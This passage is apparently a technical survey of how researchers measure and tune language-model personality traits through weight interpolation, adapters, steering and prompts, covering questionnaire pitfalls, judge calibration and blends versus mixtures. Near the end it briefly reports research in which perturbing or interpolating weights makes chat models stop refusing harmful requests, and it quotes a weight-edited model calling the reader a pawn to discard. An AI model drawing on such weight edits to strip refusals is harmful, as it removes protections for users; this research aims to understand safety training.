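Suppose that low answers favour extraversion and a model answers five items with 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. Extraversion gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points and introversion gets 1, so the model is 80% extraverted. Because neutral answers drop out, the percentage can differ a lot from a plain average of the same answers:

| Five answers | Extraversion points | Introversion points | MBTI percentage | Plain average, rescaled to 0–100 |
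|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 1 | 80 | 65 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 55 |
| 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 4 | 4 | 50 | 50 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 50 |

A model that leans slightly towards extraversion on one item and is neutral on the other four scores 100%, the same as a model that agrees strongly with all five. Changing that one answer from 2 to 4 would lower the score to 0%. The swings are smaller with 50 items, but a blend of two opposite personas might give many neutral answers.

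Questionnaire scores also depend on how the questions are asked. *CAPE* (2025) varies the randomness of sampling, the wording and order of the options, the instructions and the phrasing of the items, and also tests the effect of keeping earlier answers in the conversation. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) found that three equivalent prompts produced very different scores on almost every trait for ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) inverted the answer scale of a depression questionnaire and corrected for this when scoring. The scores of GPT-4o mini and a Llama model fell far enough to change the severity category, while a Qwen model's rose slightly. These aren't the newest models, but most persona merging experiments use models of about the same age.

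Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this by measuring activations. They prompt a model to show a trait (high), to avoid it (low), and to answer neutrally. A judge scores the high and low answers, and the final score falls between those two scores in proportion to where the neutral activations lie between the low and high ones. If the judge gives the low answers 20 and the high answers 90, and the neutral activations lie 40% of the way from low to high, the final score is 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 48.

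These scores were much steadier under rewording, but the method is awkward for testing weight arithmetic. It assumes that the trait follows a straight line through activation space, which is close to what an interpolation experiment is meant to test. It also caps a model's position at the two prompted extremes, so it can't detect a model that goes beyond them.

### Choosing what to do

Questionnaires for people assume that respondents can introspect, have stable inner states and answer consistently. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) argues that language models don't meet these assumptions, and uses a test called TRAIT instead. Lee, Lim and colleagues introduced TRAIT in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024). They expanded 71 questionnaire items into 8,000 everyday situations covering the Big Five and three antisocial traits. In one extraversion question, someone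 walks to clear their mind but finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful. Two of the four suggested actions favour company and two favour solitude. The score is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the four option letters, averaged over two orderings of the options.

Lee and colleagues compared TRAIT with the BFI on eight models. When the models could answer freely, they refused 54% of the BFI questions and 3% of the TRAIT questions. Reordering the options changed 62% of BFI answers and 34% of TRAIT answers. Paraphrasing the questions changed about a quarter of the answers on both tests.

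Baines and colleagues used TRAIT on all six of their main models. They treat it as a measure of how a model identifies itself, and they list several ways in which it can fail:

- Many of the situations suit a person better than an AI assistant.
- A model may have no coherent picture of itself to report.
- An adapter that makes a model wordy may also make it unlikely to answer with a single letter.
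- A very neurotic model might treat neuroticism as a fault and deny it.

Baines and colleagues dropped the multiple-choice tests for their model trained on pre-1930 text because it answered with digits, while the scorer looked for the letters A to D. They relied instead on a judge reading free text.

### Judges and word counts

A model judge reads an answer and rates how strongly it shows a trait. This comes closer to what a user would notice, but the ratings depend on the judge's standards. *Persona Cartography* calibrates its judge against a human-validated panel. For the pre-1930 model, Baines and colleagues also had to tell the judge not to treat old-fashioned prose as incoherent.

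Human checks suggest that model judges are better at ranking than at absolute scores. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) compared five ways of giving a model a personality, and had people and model judges rate how natural the dialogues were from 0 to 100. People gave plain prompting 74.4, while the judges gave it 39.4. The judges scored every method 18 to 39 points lower than people did, but the two rankings differed only in the order of the top two methods. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), by contrast, the judges were often more generous than people, and the rankings agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.545). A judge's score of 70 therefore means little alone, but the same judge can still be used to compare a model before and after an edit.

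Researchers can measure a persona without a judge by counting words. The program LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) measures how often a text uses words from categories such as certainty or friendship. Sun and colleagues asked each model to introduce itself in 300 words and used earlier research to choose five categories for each trait. They rescaled each category so that the lowest count among the texts became 0 and the highest became 1, then averaged the five results. Adding one extreme model to the comparison can therefore change every other model's score. The published formula also adds every category, even though the agreeableness categories include both politeness and negative emotion. Complaining therefore raises a model's agreeableness score, unless the researchers reversed some categories without reporting it. Another limitation is that a word count can't distinguish "I worry"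 from "I never worry".

Which method looks better can depend on the instrument. Sun and colleagues tried to set all five traits of the Llama model at once. With detailed personality prompts, the intended strengths had an average correlation of 0.89 with the BFI scores and 0.19 with the word counts. With their best merging method, the average correlations were 0.65 and 0.30.

### When self-description and behaviour part ways

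Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave twelve instruction-tuned models personality questionnaires and then behavioural tasks adapted from psychology. In the sycophancy task, a model answers a moral dilemma, then sees the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers record whether it changes its answer. Only about 24% of the associations between a reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

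Prompting the models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but its effect on sycophancy was indistinguishable from zero (0.03). Instruction tuning had cut the variability of Big Five self-reports by 40%, but the steadier reports still predicted little about the models' behavior.

There are two reasons to interpret this result cautiously. Han and colleagues took their expected directions from studies of people, but a model could behave consistently in a way that people do not. They also changed personas with prompts, and fine-tuning may change behavior more. *Persona Cartography* reports that moving a model along the agreeableness axis does affect sycophancy, although its control adapter changed one measure of sycophancy almost as much.

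Cho and colleagues found a case where the two kinds of measure changed together. Their method learns an input that gives a model a chosen personality, partly by training for questionnaire answers that match that personality. In dialogues between two such models with different targets, judges identified the speaker with more of the trait 75% of the time. Without the questionnaire training, this fell to 51%, about chance. Training on self-description can evidently change how a model talks. It is harder to establish whether it changes what the model does when something is at stake. Xiong, in *Psychometrically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Personas*, recommends combining validated surveys with behavioural tasks and activation measurements.

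### What to measure besides the trait

A model's trait score can improve while its output gets worse. When Cho and colleagues used activation steering to set the personality of Llama-3-8B, judges identified the higher-trait speaker 77% of the time, slightly more often than when the researchers used their own method. But the judges rated the steered dialogues only 2.6 out of 100 for naturalness.

Evaluating a persona edit therefore requires at least four other measurements: the remaining traits, coherence, instruction following, and general knowledge. An extraversion adapter, for example, may also change agreeableness. Measuring coherence usually requires a judge to read longer answers. Sun and colleagues tested instruction following with AlpacaEval, an automatic evaluation of answers to general requests, and Baines and colleagues tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

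Neither MMLU nor AlpacaEval replaces the coherence check. A model can keep choosing the right letter on MMLU while its longer answers become incoherent, and a talkative persona can lose points by not answering with a letter. An AlpacaEval judge may also mark down a correct answer for being rude, so a successful edit to lower agreeableness would look like a loss of ability.

### What counts as predictable

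The weakest useful claim is that the effect is monotonic: more of the adapter always gives more of the trait. *Persona Cartography* finds this "largely" true of its adapters. A stronger claim is that the effect is linear, which researchers usually test with the Pearson correlation between the setting $x$ and the score $y$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2 \,\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

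A user who asks for a score of 25 wants more than that. Mean absolute error is the average distance between target and outcome:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - x_i|$$

The correlation ignores the height and steepness of the line, so it can be nearly perfect when the error is large. In this invented example, model A has the higher correlation and model B is far more accurate:

| Target | Model A | Model B |
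|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10 |
| 25 | 66 | 15 |
| 50 | 70 | 60 |
| 75 | 74 | 65 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 |
| **Correlation** | **0.997** | **0.966** |
| **Mean absolute error** | **28.4** | **10.0** |

A model that always scored 50, whatever the target, would have an error of 30, only slightly worse than model A's. Relabelling model A's dial, so that a user who wants 70 sets it to 50, would fix only part of the problem, because no setting between 0 and 100 gives a score below 60.

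Cho and colleagues found a milder version of this. With personality prompts on Llama, the correlation between target and score was 0.93, but the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 20.7. Always answering 50 would give 28.9. (They measured the correlation by varying one trait at a time and the error on random profiles of all five, so some of the error may come from setting five traits at once.)

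The scaling coefficient α does not specify what score the edited model should get. Measuring the error at α = 0.5 requires choosing a target score first, perhaps halfway between the scores of the starting model and the fine-tune. A correlation between α and the score requires no target, so it is easier to report, and a high correlation is easier to achieve than a low error.

Errors also depend on which questionnaire the method was tuned on. *Fusian* trains its blending policy on the same questionnaire used for its final scores, so its low errors may partly come from fitting that questionnaire. Cho and colleagues trained on two questionnaires and tested on two others.

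Finally, an effect may be predictable under one prompt but not another, so an edit intended for conversation needs to be tested in conversation. On OLMo-2-13B, the correlation for personality prompts was 0.94 when the questionnaire required a single-digit answer and 0.65 when the questions were asked in ordinary conversation. For one trained method on Llama, the change of format raised the correlation from −0.10 to 0.67.

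### What an average can hide

A model with half-strength extraversion might give moderately sociable answers every time, or it might give exuberant answers half the time and withdrawn ones the other half. If the first model's answers all score 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the second's are split evenly between 1 and 5, both models average 3. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of the ratings, is 0 for the first model and 2 for the second.

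In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model without chat training, had an average extraversion score of 3.23, close to the human average of 3.41. But its standard deviation was 1.98, compared with 1.07 for people, because the model chose "very accurate", the first option, for 99% of the statements. That answer scores 5 on items that count towards a trait and 1 on reversed items, so the average mostly reflected the mix of items in the questionnaire. When Song and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the score became 2.72, about as far below the midpoint of 3 as the original score was above it.

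This split came from a preference for one position on the list, but a merged model could produce the same average by switching between its two source characters. Asking each question many times can test for this. If the scores differ between questions but agree within each one, the situation determines which character appears. If the scores for a single question split, the character varies from one sample to the next.

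Some variation between situations is normal even without an edit. Lee and colleagues gave eight unedited models five situations based on one description of agreeableness. The answers split three to two in 52% of cases and all agreed in only 12%. TRAIT can't show whether a single answer is moderate, because each option is either high or low. A judge's rating of free text can, but a judge may also give a 3 to a reply that opens warmly and ends coldly, so someone has to read the reply to tell the two apart.

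## Setting the strength of one trait

The scaling coefficient α adjusts the strength of a trait, but the effect of a given value isn't known in advance. Researchers have to build and test models at many values of α to learn what each one does and how far α can go before the model stops writing sensibly.

### Running a sweep

1. Choose a range of α. Going from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 covers the starting model, the fine-tune and an equal distance beyond it.
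2. Build the model $\theta_{\text{start}} + \alpha\tau$ at each setting. With an adapter, one file is enough for all of them, since only the multiplier changes.
3. Score the trait several times at each setting on the same prompts, and do the same for a control adapter.
4. Measure coherence, instruction following and general knowledge at the same settings. The usable range ends where these begin to fall, even if the trait score is still rising.
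5. Read the curve backwards. If the model scores 3.2 at α = 0.4 and 3.8 at α = 0.6, a user who wants 3.5 should try 0.5.

The last step fails where the curve is flat, because many settings give the same score there. It also fails when the target is outside the measured range, because no setting can reach it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) met this limit in *Persona Dosing*, using a method that edits activations. They calibrated its strength against measured trait expression, then requested 28 target levels from each of three models. Only 14 to 22 of the targets were reachable, depending on the model, and the average error for those was 4.7 to 6.2 points.

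### From the starting model outwards

Sun and colleagues swept all ten of their personality vectors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 20 strengths from 0.1 to 2.0, which made 200 models, and gave each model the questionnaire interview. The correlation between α and the trait score was above 0.9. Agreeableness covered nearly the whole 1-to-5 scale, from 1.1 with the low vector to 4.9 with the high one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern. (Chen and Pan tested the same method in *Fusian* with less favourable results, and negative values of α bring problems of their own.)

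A correlation above 0.9 doesn't require a straight-line relationship. The low-agreeableness model scored 1.33 at α = 1, down 2.91 points from the original model, and raising α to 2 could have lowered the score by only about another 0.23. If the score fell steadily to 1.33 at α = 1 and then more slowly to 1.1 at α = 2, the correlation over the 20 strengths would still be 0.91.

The questionnaire score can't go below 1, so it had little room to fall further, but the writing still changed. At α = 1, the low-agreeableness model wrote that it was only interested in people who could help it achieve its goal. At α = 2, it wrote that it was a winner, that the reader was a pawn in its game, and that it would discard them like trash. Someone who set the strength by questionnaire score alone could choose the α = 2 model believing it was much like the α = 1 model.

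Sun and colleagues found no notable change in instruction following at scaling factors between 0.1 and 2.0. *Persona Cartography* reports that its adapters preserve benchmark performance "at moderate scales". Performance fell at larger scales, though much less for the larger models.

It can be hard to tell whether a model is expressing a trait strongly or breaking down. Baines and colleagues asked their model trained on pre-1930 text how to resist returning to a distracting place or habit, and raised the strength (α) of the low-conscientiousness adapter step by step. The unedited model recommended a counter-attraction, such as hunting and fishing for a man who gambles. At α = 1, the answer was shorter and vaguer. At 1.5, the model complained in the first person about being disturbed and put its own comfort first. At 2, the whole answer was "by not going back." That may be a very unconscientious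 reply or the start of a breakdown, and a trait score is not enough to tell which.

### Between two opposite fine-tunes

A researcher with models fine-tuned toward opposite ends of a trait can also interpolate between their weights directly. In *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, then interpolated between the two. Perplexity stayed level throughout. As the weights moved toward the positive model, favourable words became steadily more likely after the prompt "The movie was", and unfavourable ones less likely. The text kept getting more positive for some distance past the positive model.

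Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation Yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, extended this to five styles: simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humour. They used the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, a 2023 model now well out of date. For each style, they trained one adapter for the low end and one for the high end, then blended the two. The low-style model is at α = 0 and the high-style model is at α = 1, so α = 0 is not the starting model. They used each blend to generate three continuations for each of 1,000 story prompts, and a classifier to estimate the probability that the text had the style.

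Politeness, formality and simplicity rose roughly linearly with α, while sentiment and humour rose but flattened near both ends. The blends stayed predictable a little beyond the fine-tunes, from about α = −1 to α = 2. Outside that range, perplexity rose sharply, the text became less varied, and the style scores changed erratically.

They also tested how closely a blend at an intermediate setting matches a model trained on mixed data. For α = 0.25, for example, they trained a new model on data that was one quarter high-style and three quarters low-style, and compared its score with the blend's. The average gap was 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.109 for DExperts, an older method that runs three models at once and combines their outputs. The blend's gap was smallest for formality (0.006) and largest for humour (0.105), where DExperts was closer.

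These dials control more than the traits they are named for. The "simple" model was fine-tuned on short children's stories and the "complex" one on chapters of novels, so the dial probably changes subject matter as well as simplicity. The classifiers were trained on held-out parts of the same datasets and would count that change as success. Some of the flattening in sentiment and humour may also come from the classifier, because the probability it outputs can't exceed 1.

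In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoided the ceiling for three of their five styles by using counts, such as syllables per word for vocabulary difficulty. When they asked for two adjectives to describe a teacher, the fine-tune for easy vocabulary averaged 1.60 syllables per word, the one for hard vocabulary 1.94, and a blend of the two 1.76. Models extrapolated beyond the two fine-tunes averaged 1.12 (the teacher is "smart and caring") and 2.31 (the teacher has "erudition and pedagogical efficacy").

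Their blends of Qwen2.5-3B showed no sudden drop in quality from α = −0.5 to 1.5. Vocabulary difficulty and sentence complexity closely followed a straight line. Errors from a straight-line fit were roughly ten times larger for sentiment and politeness, which they scored with classifiers. A ceiling on classifier scores can't fully explain this, because response length, a token count, was nearly as far from linear. Politeness was among the linear traits on Llama 2 but was the least linear on Qwen2.5-3B, so the shape of a curve measured on one model with one instrument does not reliably predict its shape on another model or with another instrument.

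### Which line to use

The weight differences of the high and low fine-tunes are roughly $p + h$ and $p - h$, where $p$ is the shared component and $h$ is the trait. Rofin and colleagues also tried a third path, which starts from the original model and moves in the direction from the low fine-tune to the high one.

| Path | Weights | Shared component | Trait component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model to high fine-tune | $\theta_{\text{start}} + \alpha\,\tau_{\text{high}}$ | $\alpha p$ | $\alpha h$ |
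| Low fine-tune to high fine-tune | $(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{low}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{high}}$ | $p$ | $(2\alpha - 1)h$ |
| Starting model, moved from low towards high | $\theta_{\text{start}} + \alpha(\theta_{\text{high}} - \theta_{\text{low}})$ | $0$ | $2\alpha h$ |

Interpolating from the starting model to one fine-tune suits cases where α = 0 should return the ordinary model, or where only one fine-tune exists. The shared component grows along with the trait, so a stronger persona also has more of whatever manner the training recipe adds. If one direction uses a high-trait fine-tune and the other a low-trait one, the score will probably change at a different rate on each side of α = 0. At α = 1, Sun and colleagues' low-agreeableness vector moved the score more than six times as far as their high-agreeableness vector.

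Moving along the line between the two fine-tunes varies only the trait and keeps the shared component $p$ constant. This suits cases where the fine-tunes learned something that every setting needs. For example, Wang and colleagues began with a model that had no chat training, so $p$ included the ability to answer requests. The disadvantage is that no setting recovers the original model, because all of $p$ remains even at the midpoint, where the trait components cancel.

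The third path removes the shared component, which helps when the starting model is already a good assistant and both fine-tunes are available. On neutral prompts, Rofin and colleagues found that it made text about as positive as the direct blend did, with better perplexity and grammar. The direct blend kept drifting into the style of film reviews. (They measured perplexity with a larger GPT-2, which would favour text that sounds like GPT-2 anyway.)

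The trait may respond less with this method. When Wang and colleagues applied their style differences to the ready-made chat version of Qwen2.5-3B, four of the five styles changed at 35% to 76% of the earlier rate, while the fifth, length, changed faster. They suggest that a neutral model has less room to change than one that starts at an extreme. The chat version had also been trained differently, so the starting point may not be the only cause.

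The table shows that the same α gives different amounts of the trait component on different lines. At α = 2, the line from the starting model is at $2p + 2h$, while the line between the fine-tunes is at $p + 3h$. The limits that Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found, at about −1 and 2, therefore lie at about three times the trait component of a fine-tune. Sun and colleagues stopped at twice the trait component, which may be part of the reason they saw no collapse.

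### Prompts and activation methods

A prompt is the easiest way to set a trait, but words give only coarse control over its strength. Sun and colleagues' prompts listed five adjectives and adjusted them with "a bit", no modifier or "very", giving three strengths in each direction.

They also tried a method that edits neurons while the model runs. It raises the activity of neurons associated with the wanted trait and keeps the activity of those associated with its opposite from going above zero. Over the strengths they tested, agreeableness ranged from 3.0 to 4.2, compared with 1.1 to 4.9 for the personality vectors. The unedited model scored 4.24, so the neuron edits made it less agreeable but never more. Both methods used coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0, but the coefficients measure different things, and stronger neuron edits might have widened the range.

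*Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared rank-64 adapters, activation steering and prompts containing worked examples. The table shows the results averaged over the five traits. Trait gain is the increase in a classifier's 0-to-1 score. The other columns give the change in accuracy on MMLU and on GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for AI assistants.

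| Model and method | Trait gain | MMLU | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, prompt | +0.69 | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B, adapter | +0.74 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Gemma-2-2B, steering | +0.39 | −0.26 | −0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompt | +0.65 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3-8B, adapter | +0.75 | −0.01 | +0.02 |

Handa and colleagues conclude that adapters shift traits the most but reduce ability more than prompts do. Their figures support the claim about ability only for GAIA on the small Gemma model. Adapters lowered MMLU scores no more than prompts did, and Llama scored slightly higher with adapters than with prompts on both benchmarks.

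Steering does poorly in this table, but each method was tested at only one strength, and a gentler setting might have done better. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by matching the methods on coherence. Steering with a constant vector at every layer then produced more of the trait than prompting did on two of three models, and a version that adjusts its strength to each activation did so on all three.

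Activation methods need a sweep for the same reasons that weight edits do. For each trait, *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten strengths up to the best one it had found. In that range, the trait rose almost linearly and the text was mostly fluent. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), answers degraded into gibberish once the coefficient passed 0.4. That threshold does not apply to other models or steering vectors, because a coefficient's effect depends on the length of the vector it multiplies.

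### Holding the strength over a conversation

A setting that gives the right trait strength in the first answer may not keep it there through a long conversation. Baines and colleagues tested this by measuring the openness of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over 15-turn conversations. They chose openness because they guessed that it reflects a model's willingness to role-play, and they tried to lower it with a system prompt, an adapter and activation capping. Capping, the method from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), changes activations only when they pass a limit along a chosen direction, and sets them back to that limit.

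Without any of these, the model's openness varied a lot. The system prompt lowered openness at first, but it drifted back to the level of the unedited model. With the adapter or capping, it stayed down for all 15 turns. Coherence was slightly higher with the adapter than with capping.

A likely explanation is that a system prompt appears only at the start of a conversation, so the text that follows can dilute its effect. An adapter changes the computation for every word, however long the conversation gets, and capping is also applied at each step.

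The experiment used only 20 conversations per condition, one trait and one model with eight billion weights. Larger models may follow a persona prompt better. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues) found that on GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, a simple system prompt produced a persona at least as deep as fine-tuning did, where depth means how fully the model identifies and speaks as the character. However, a persona that is deep in the first answer can still be gone by the fifteenth.

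Baines and colleagues also did not match the three methods for strength, so the size of each drop in openness is weak evidence about which method is better. The prompt's effect may have faded partly because the prompt was weak. A better test would tune all three methods to the same openness score on the first turn and then continue the conversations.

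## Why the midpoint may not be an intermediate character

At α = 0.5, a model's weights are halfway between the starting model and the fine-tune, but its behaviour may not be. It may still act almost entirely like the starting model, or it may switch between the two characters from one answer to the next.

### From weights to answers

Suppose that a judge marks each answer as in character or not, and that the log-odds of an in-character answer are −4 + 8α. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, so 0 means 50%.) This invented relationship is perfectly even, because each step in α adds the same amount to the log-odds. The rate of in-character answers is

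$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,4 - 8\alpha}},$$

which is far from even:

| α | Log-odds | In-character answers | At half the sampling temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 0.03% |
| 0.25 | −2 | 12% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 99.97% |

The rate rises by 76 percentage points between α = 0.25 and α = 0.75, and by only 10 points in each of the outer quarters. The rate passes 50% at the midpoint only because of the numbers chosen; with log-odds of −6 + 8α, the midpoint model would be in character 12% of the time.

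The last column shows the effect of the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. At each step the model gives every candidate word a raw score, called a logit, and the sampler divides the logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. For a choice between two words, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. At a temperature of zero the sampler always takes the top word, so the choice flips all at once at α = 0.5. (The table treats the whole answer as if it depended on one such choice.)

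Real answers contain many choices, and the early ones influence the rest. A reply that opens with an apology will probably continue kindly. Suppose an answer has three places where the model picks a warm or a cold phrase. Each warm phrase adds 2 to the log-odds that each later phrase is warm, and each cold phrase subtracts 2. At α = 0.25, the first phrase is warm 12% of the time, the second 7.5% and the third 6.4%. At α = 0.75, the figures are 88%, 92.5% and 93.6%. The later parts of an answer therefore change more steeply with α than the opening.

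At the midpoint, each of the three phrases is warm 50% of the time, but about 86% of answers are warm throughout or cold throughout, compared with 25% if the phrases were chosen independently. If the opening determined the rest of the answer, the curve would be no steeper than the curve for the opening alone, but every answer would be entirely in one character.

Language models commit early in at least one kind of text. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) reports that, on maths and science questions, models in a long reasoning mode settled on their final answer about a quarter of the way through the text, and models without that mode did so 39% to 48% of the way through. Tone may settle at a different point than an answer does.

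### Telling a blend from a mixture

A midpoint model is a blend if every answer is moderate, and a mixture if some answers come out in one character and some in the other. The spread of the scores helps to tell them apart. If a fraction $w$ of answers resemble source model A and the rest resemble source model B, the variance of the scores is

$$w\,\sigma_A^2 + (1-w)\,\sigma_B^2 + w(1-w)(\mu_A - \mu_B)^2,$$

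where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of each source model's scores. Suppose the source models average 2 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. An even mixture then has a standard deviation of 1.1, while a blend that is about as consistent as its sources has one of 0.5.

This gives a practical test:

1. Choose open-ended prompts on which the two source models clearly differ.
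2. Sample about 30 answers to each prompt from both sources and from the midpoint model, at the temperature that users will have. (At a temperature of zero, each prompt gives only one answer.)
3. Have a judge score the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
4. For each prompt, pool answers from the two sources in the proportion that matches the midpoint model's average. If the midpoint scores are spread like the pooled ones, the model is a mixture. If they cluster between the two sources, it may be a blend.
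5. Score the first and second halves of each midpoint answer separately.

The last step detects a case that whole-answer scores miss. *PersonaManifold* (2026) steered a model's activations from a conflict-averse paediatrician to a combative trial lawyer and asked the model how it would respond to public criticism from a colleague. At the midpoint of the straight line between the two personas, the model wrote that it would "both appreciate and challenge the criticism", which the paper labels incoherent. The example shows that such answers occur, but not how often, because the paper chose a pair of personas for which it predicted a straight line would work badly, and it edited activations rather than weights.

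| Behaviour at the midpoint | Answers to the same prompt | Averages for different prompts | Halves of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Mixture that varies by sample | Far apart | Similar | Similar |
| Mixture that varies by prompt | Similar | Far apart | Similar |
| Two characters in one answer | Similar | Similar | Far apart |

### A switch between two finished models

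The clearest direct test of whether behavior jumps as two finished models are blended concerns a way of reasoning. In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) blended two official versions of Qwen3-4B, one that answers directly and one that first writes a long chain of reasoning and closes it with a special marker. They counted how many answers contained the marker. In the table, λ is the reasoning model's share of the blend. AIME is a mathematics competition, and IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions.

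| λ | AIME answers with the marker | AIME accuracy | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 46.6% | 83.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 52.2% | 79.7% |
| 0.4 | 1.4% | 55.8% | 70.2% |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| 0.6 | 100.0% | 71.0% | 85.9% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 80.5% | 86.9% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 80.4% | 86.6% |

Nearly all of the change in the marker happens between λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6. In one step of 0.1, the share of answers with the marker rises from 1.4% to 59.6%. That is an increase of about 4.6 in log-odds, or 46 per unit of λ, compared with 8 in the invented example. At the midpoint the model is a mixture, at least in this respect, because an answer either has the marker or doesn't.

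The midpoint model also followed instructions worse than either parent. Wu and colleagues attribute this to prompts with length limits. At λ = 0.4, the average IFEval answer was 6,492 tokens long, compared with 1,174 and 2,091 for the parents. Averaging two models' weights can therefore produce behaviour well outside the range between the parents.

The switch may be less sudden than the marker count suggests. In one published example, the λ = 0.4 model is asked whether it considers itself smart. It deliberates for a paragraph, much as the reasoning model does, then writes the wrong marker (one for calling a tool) and answers. This would count as an answer without reasoning. Some of the deliberation evidently emerges earlier in the interpolation than the correct marker does, which would also help explain the very long answers at λ = 0.4.

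The switching point depends on the model and the question. At λ = 0.55 in a larger pair, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the marker appeared in 1.5% of AIME answers, 34% of IFEval answers and 35% of answers to hard science questions. The same λ can therefore produce one character on some topics and a different one on others.

Wu and colleagues also blended only some of the 4B model's 36 layers at λ = 0.8 and kept the direct-answer model's weights in the rest. The marker appeared in 10.6% of AIME answers when they blended the middle third, 31.2% when they blended the last third, and 100% when they blended both. Adding the two rates would predict 42% for both, while adding the changes in log-odds predicts at least 99%, given that the direct-answer model used the marker in none of its 1,920 answers. This is good evidence that log-odds are the better scale for predicting this behaviour, though it comes from one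 model and one benchmark.

In other interpolations between finished models, behaviour changed gradually. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) merged a model trained on multiple-choice questions with one trained on free-form answers. As the merge ratio changed, the share of answers using bottom-up reasoning on one maths benchmark fell steadily from about 85% to 15%. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) interpolated between models with weaker and stronger safety training, and the success rate of attacks fell gradually toward the stronger model.

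In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a sharper pattern when they moved four chat models' weights in random directions. The models kept refusing harmful requests up to some distance and then stopped almost at once, while their scores on general-knowledge questions declined gradually. Because the experiment always used the most probable word, the response to each prompt had to change abruptly, but the sharp drop in the average over 80 prompts means that many responses changed at about the same distance. Random directions don't lead to another trained model, however. On the line from the untuned Llama-2-7B to its chat version, safety barely changed near the chat model. *AsFT* (2025) found that the width of the safe region depends on the direction in which the weights move.

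These findings are compatible with a loss that changes smoothly as the weights are blended. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* argues that no blend of a direct-answer model and a reasoning model has a loss more than slightly above that of the worse parent. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) found that loss and accuracy changed smoothly between base and further-trained models. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, AIME accuracy also rose fairly steadily while the style of the answers switched.

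### Mixing outputs instead of weights

One can also run both models at every word and combine their outputs. This takes twice as much computation but makes it easier to see when a midpoint is a blend.

Suppose a cold model and a warm model each assign logits to a cold, a neutral and a warm word. The cold model's logits are 4, 3 and −4, and the warm model's are −4, 3 and 4. The neutral word ranks a close second in both.

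| | Cold word | Neutral word | Warm word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold model | 73% | 27% | 0.02% |
| Warm model | 0.02% | 27% | 73% |
| Average of the probabilities | 37% | 27% | 37% |
| Average of the logits | 5% | 91% | 5% |

Averaging the probabilities gives a mixture, because the neutral word never becomes more likely than it was in the source models. Averaging the logits gives a blend, because only the neutral word scores well in both. If both models gave the neutral word a logit of −2, averaging the logits would also give a mixture, with 47% for each extreme. A blend needs a moderate option that scores reasonably well in both source models. Many such options exist between a blunt reply and a gushing one, but none exists for a reasoning marker, which a model either writes or leaves out.

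Averaging weights should give similar results to averaging logits if the fine-tunes are close enough to the starting model for the logits to change linearly with the weights. Rofin and colleagues use this to explain a result on GPT-2 Large. They compared shifting the starting model's weights along the difference between its positive-sentiment and negative-sentiment fine-tunes with adding the difference between the fine-tunes' logits to the starting model's logits. The two sentiment curves were smooth and almost identical for strengths from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues' models are newer and had much more extensive further training, so the linear approximation may fail for them.

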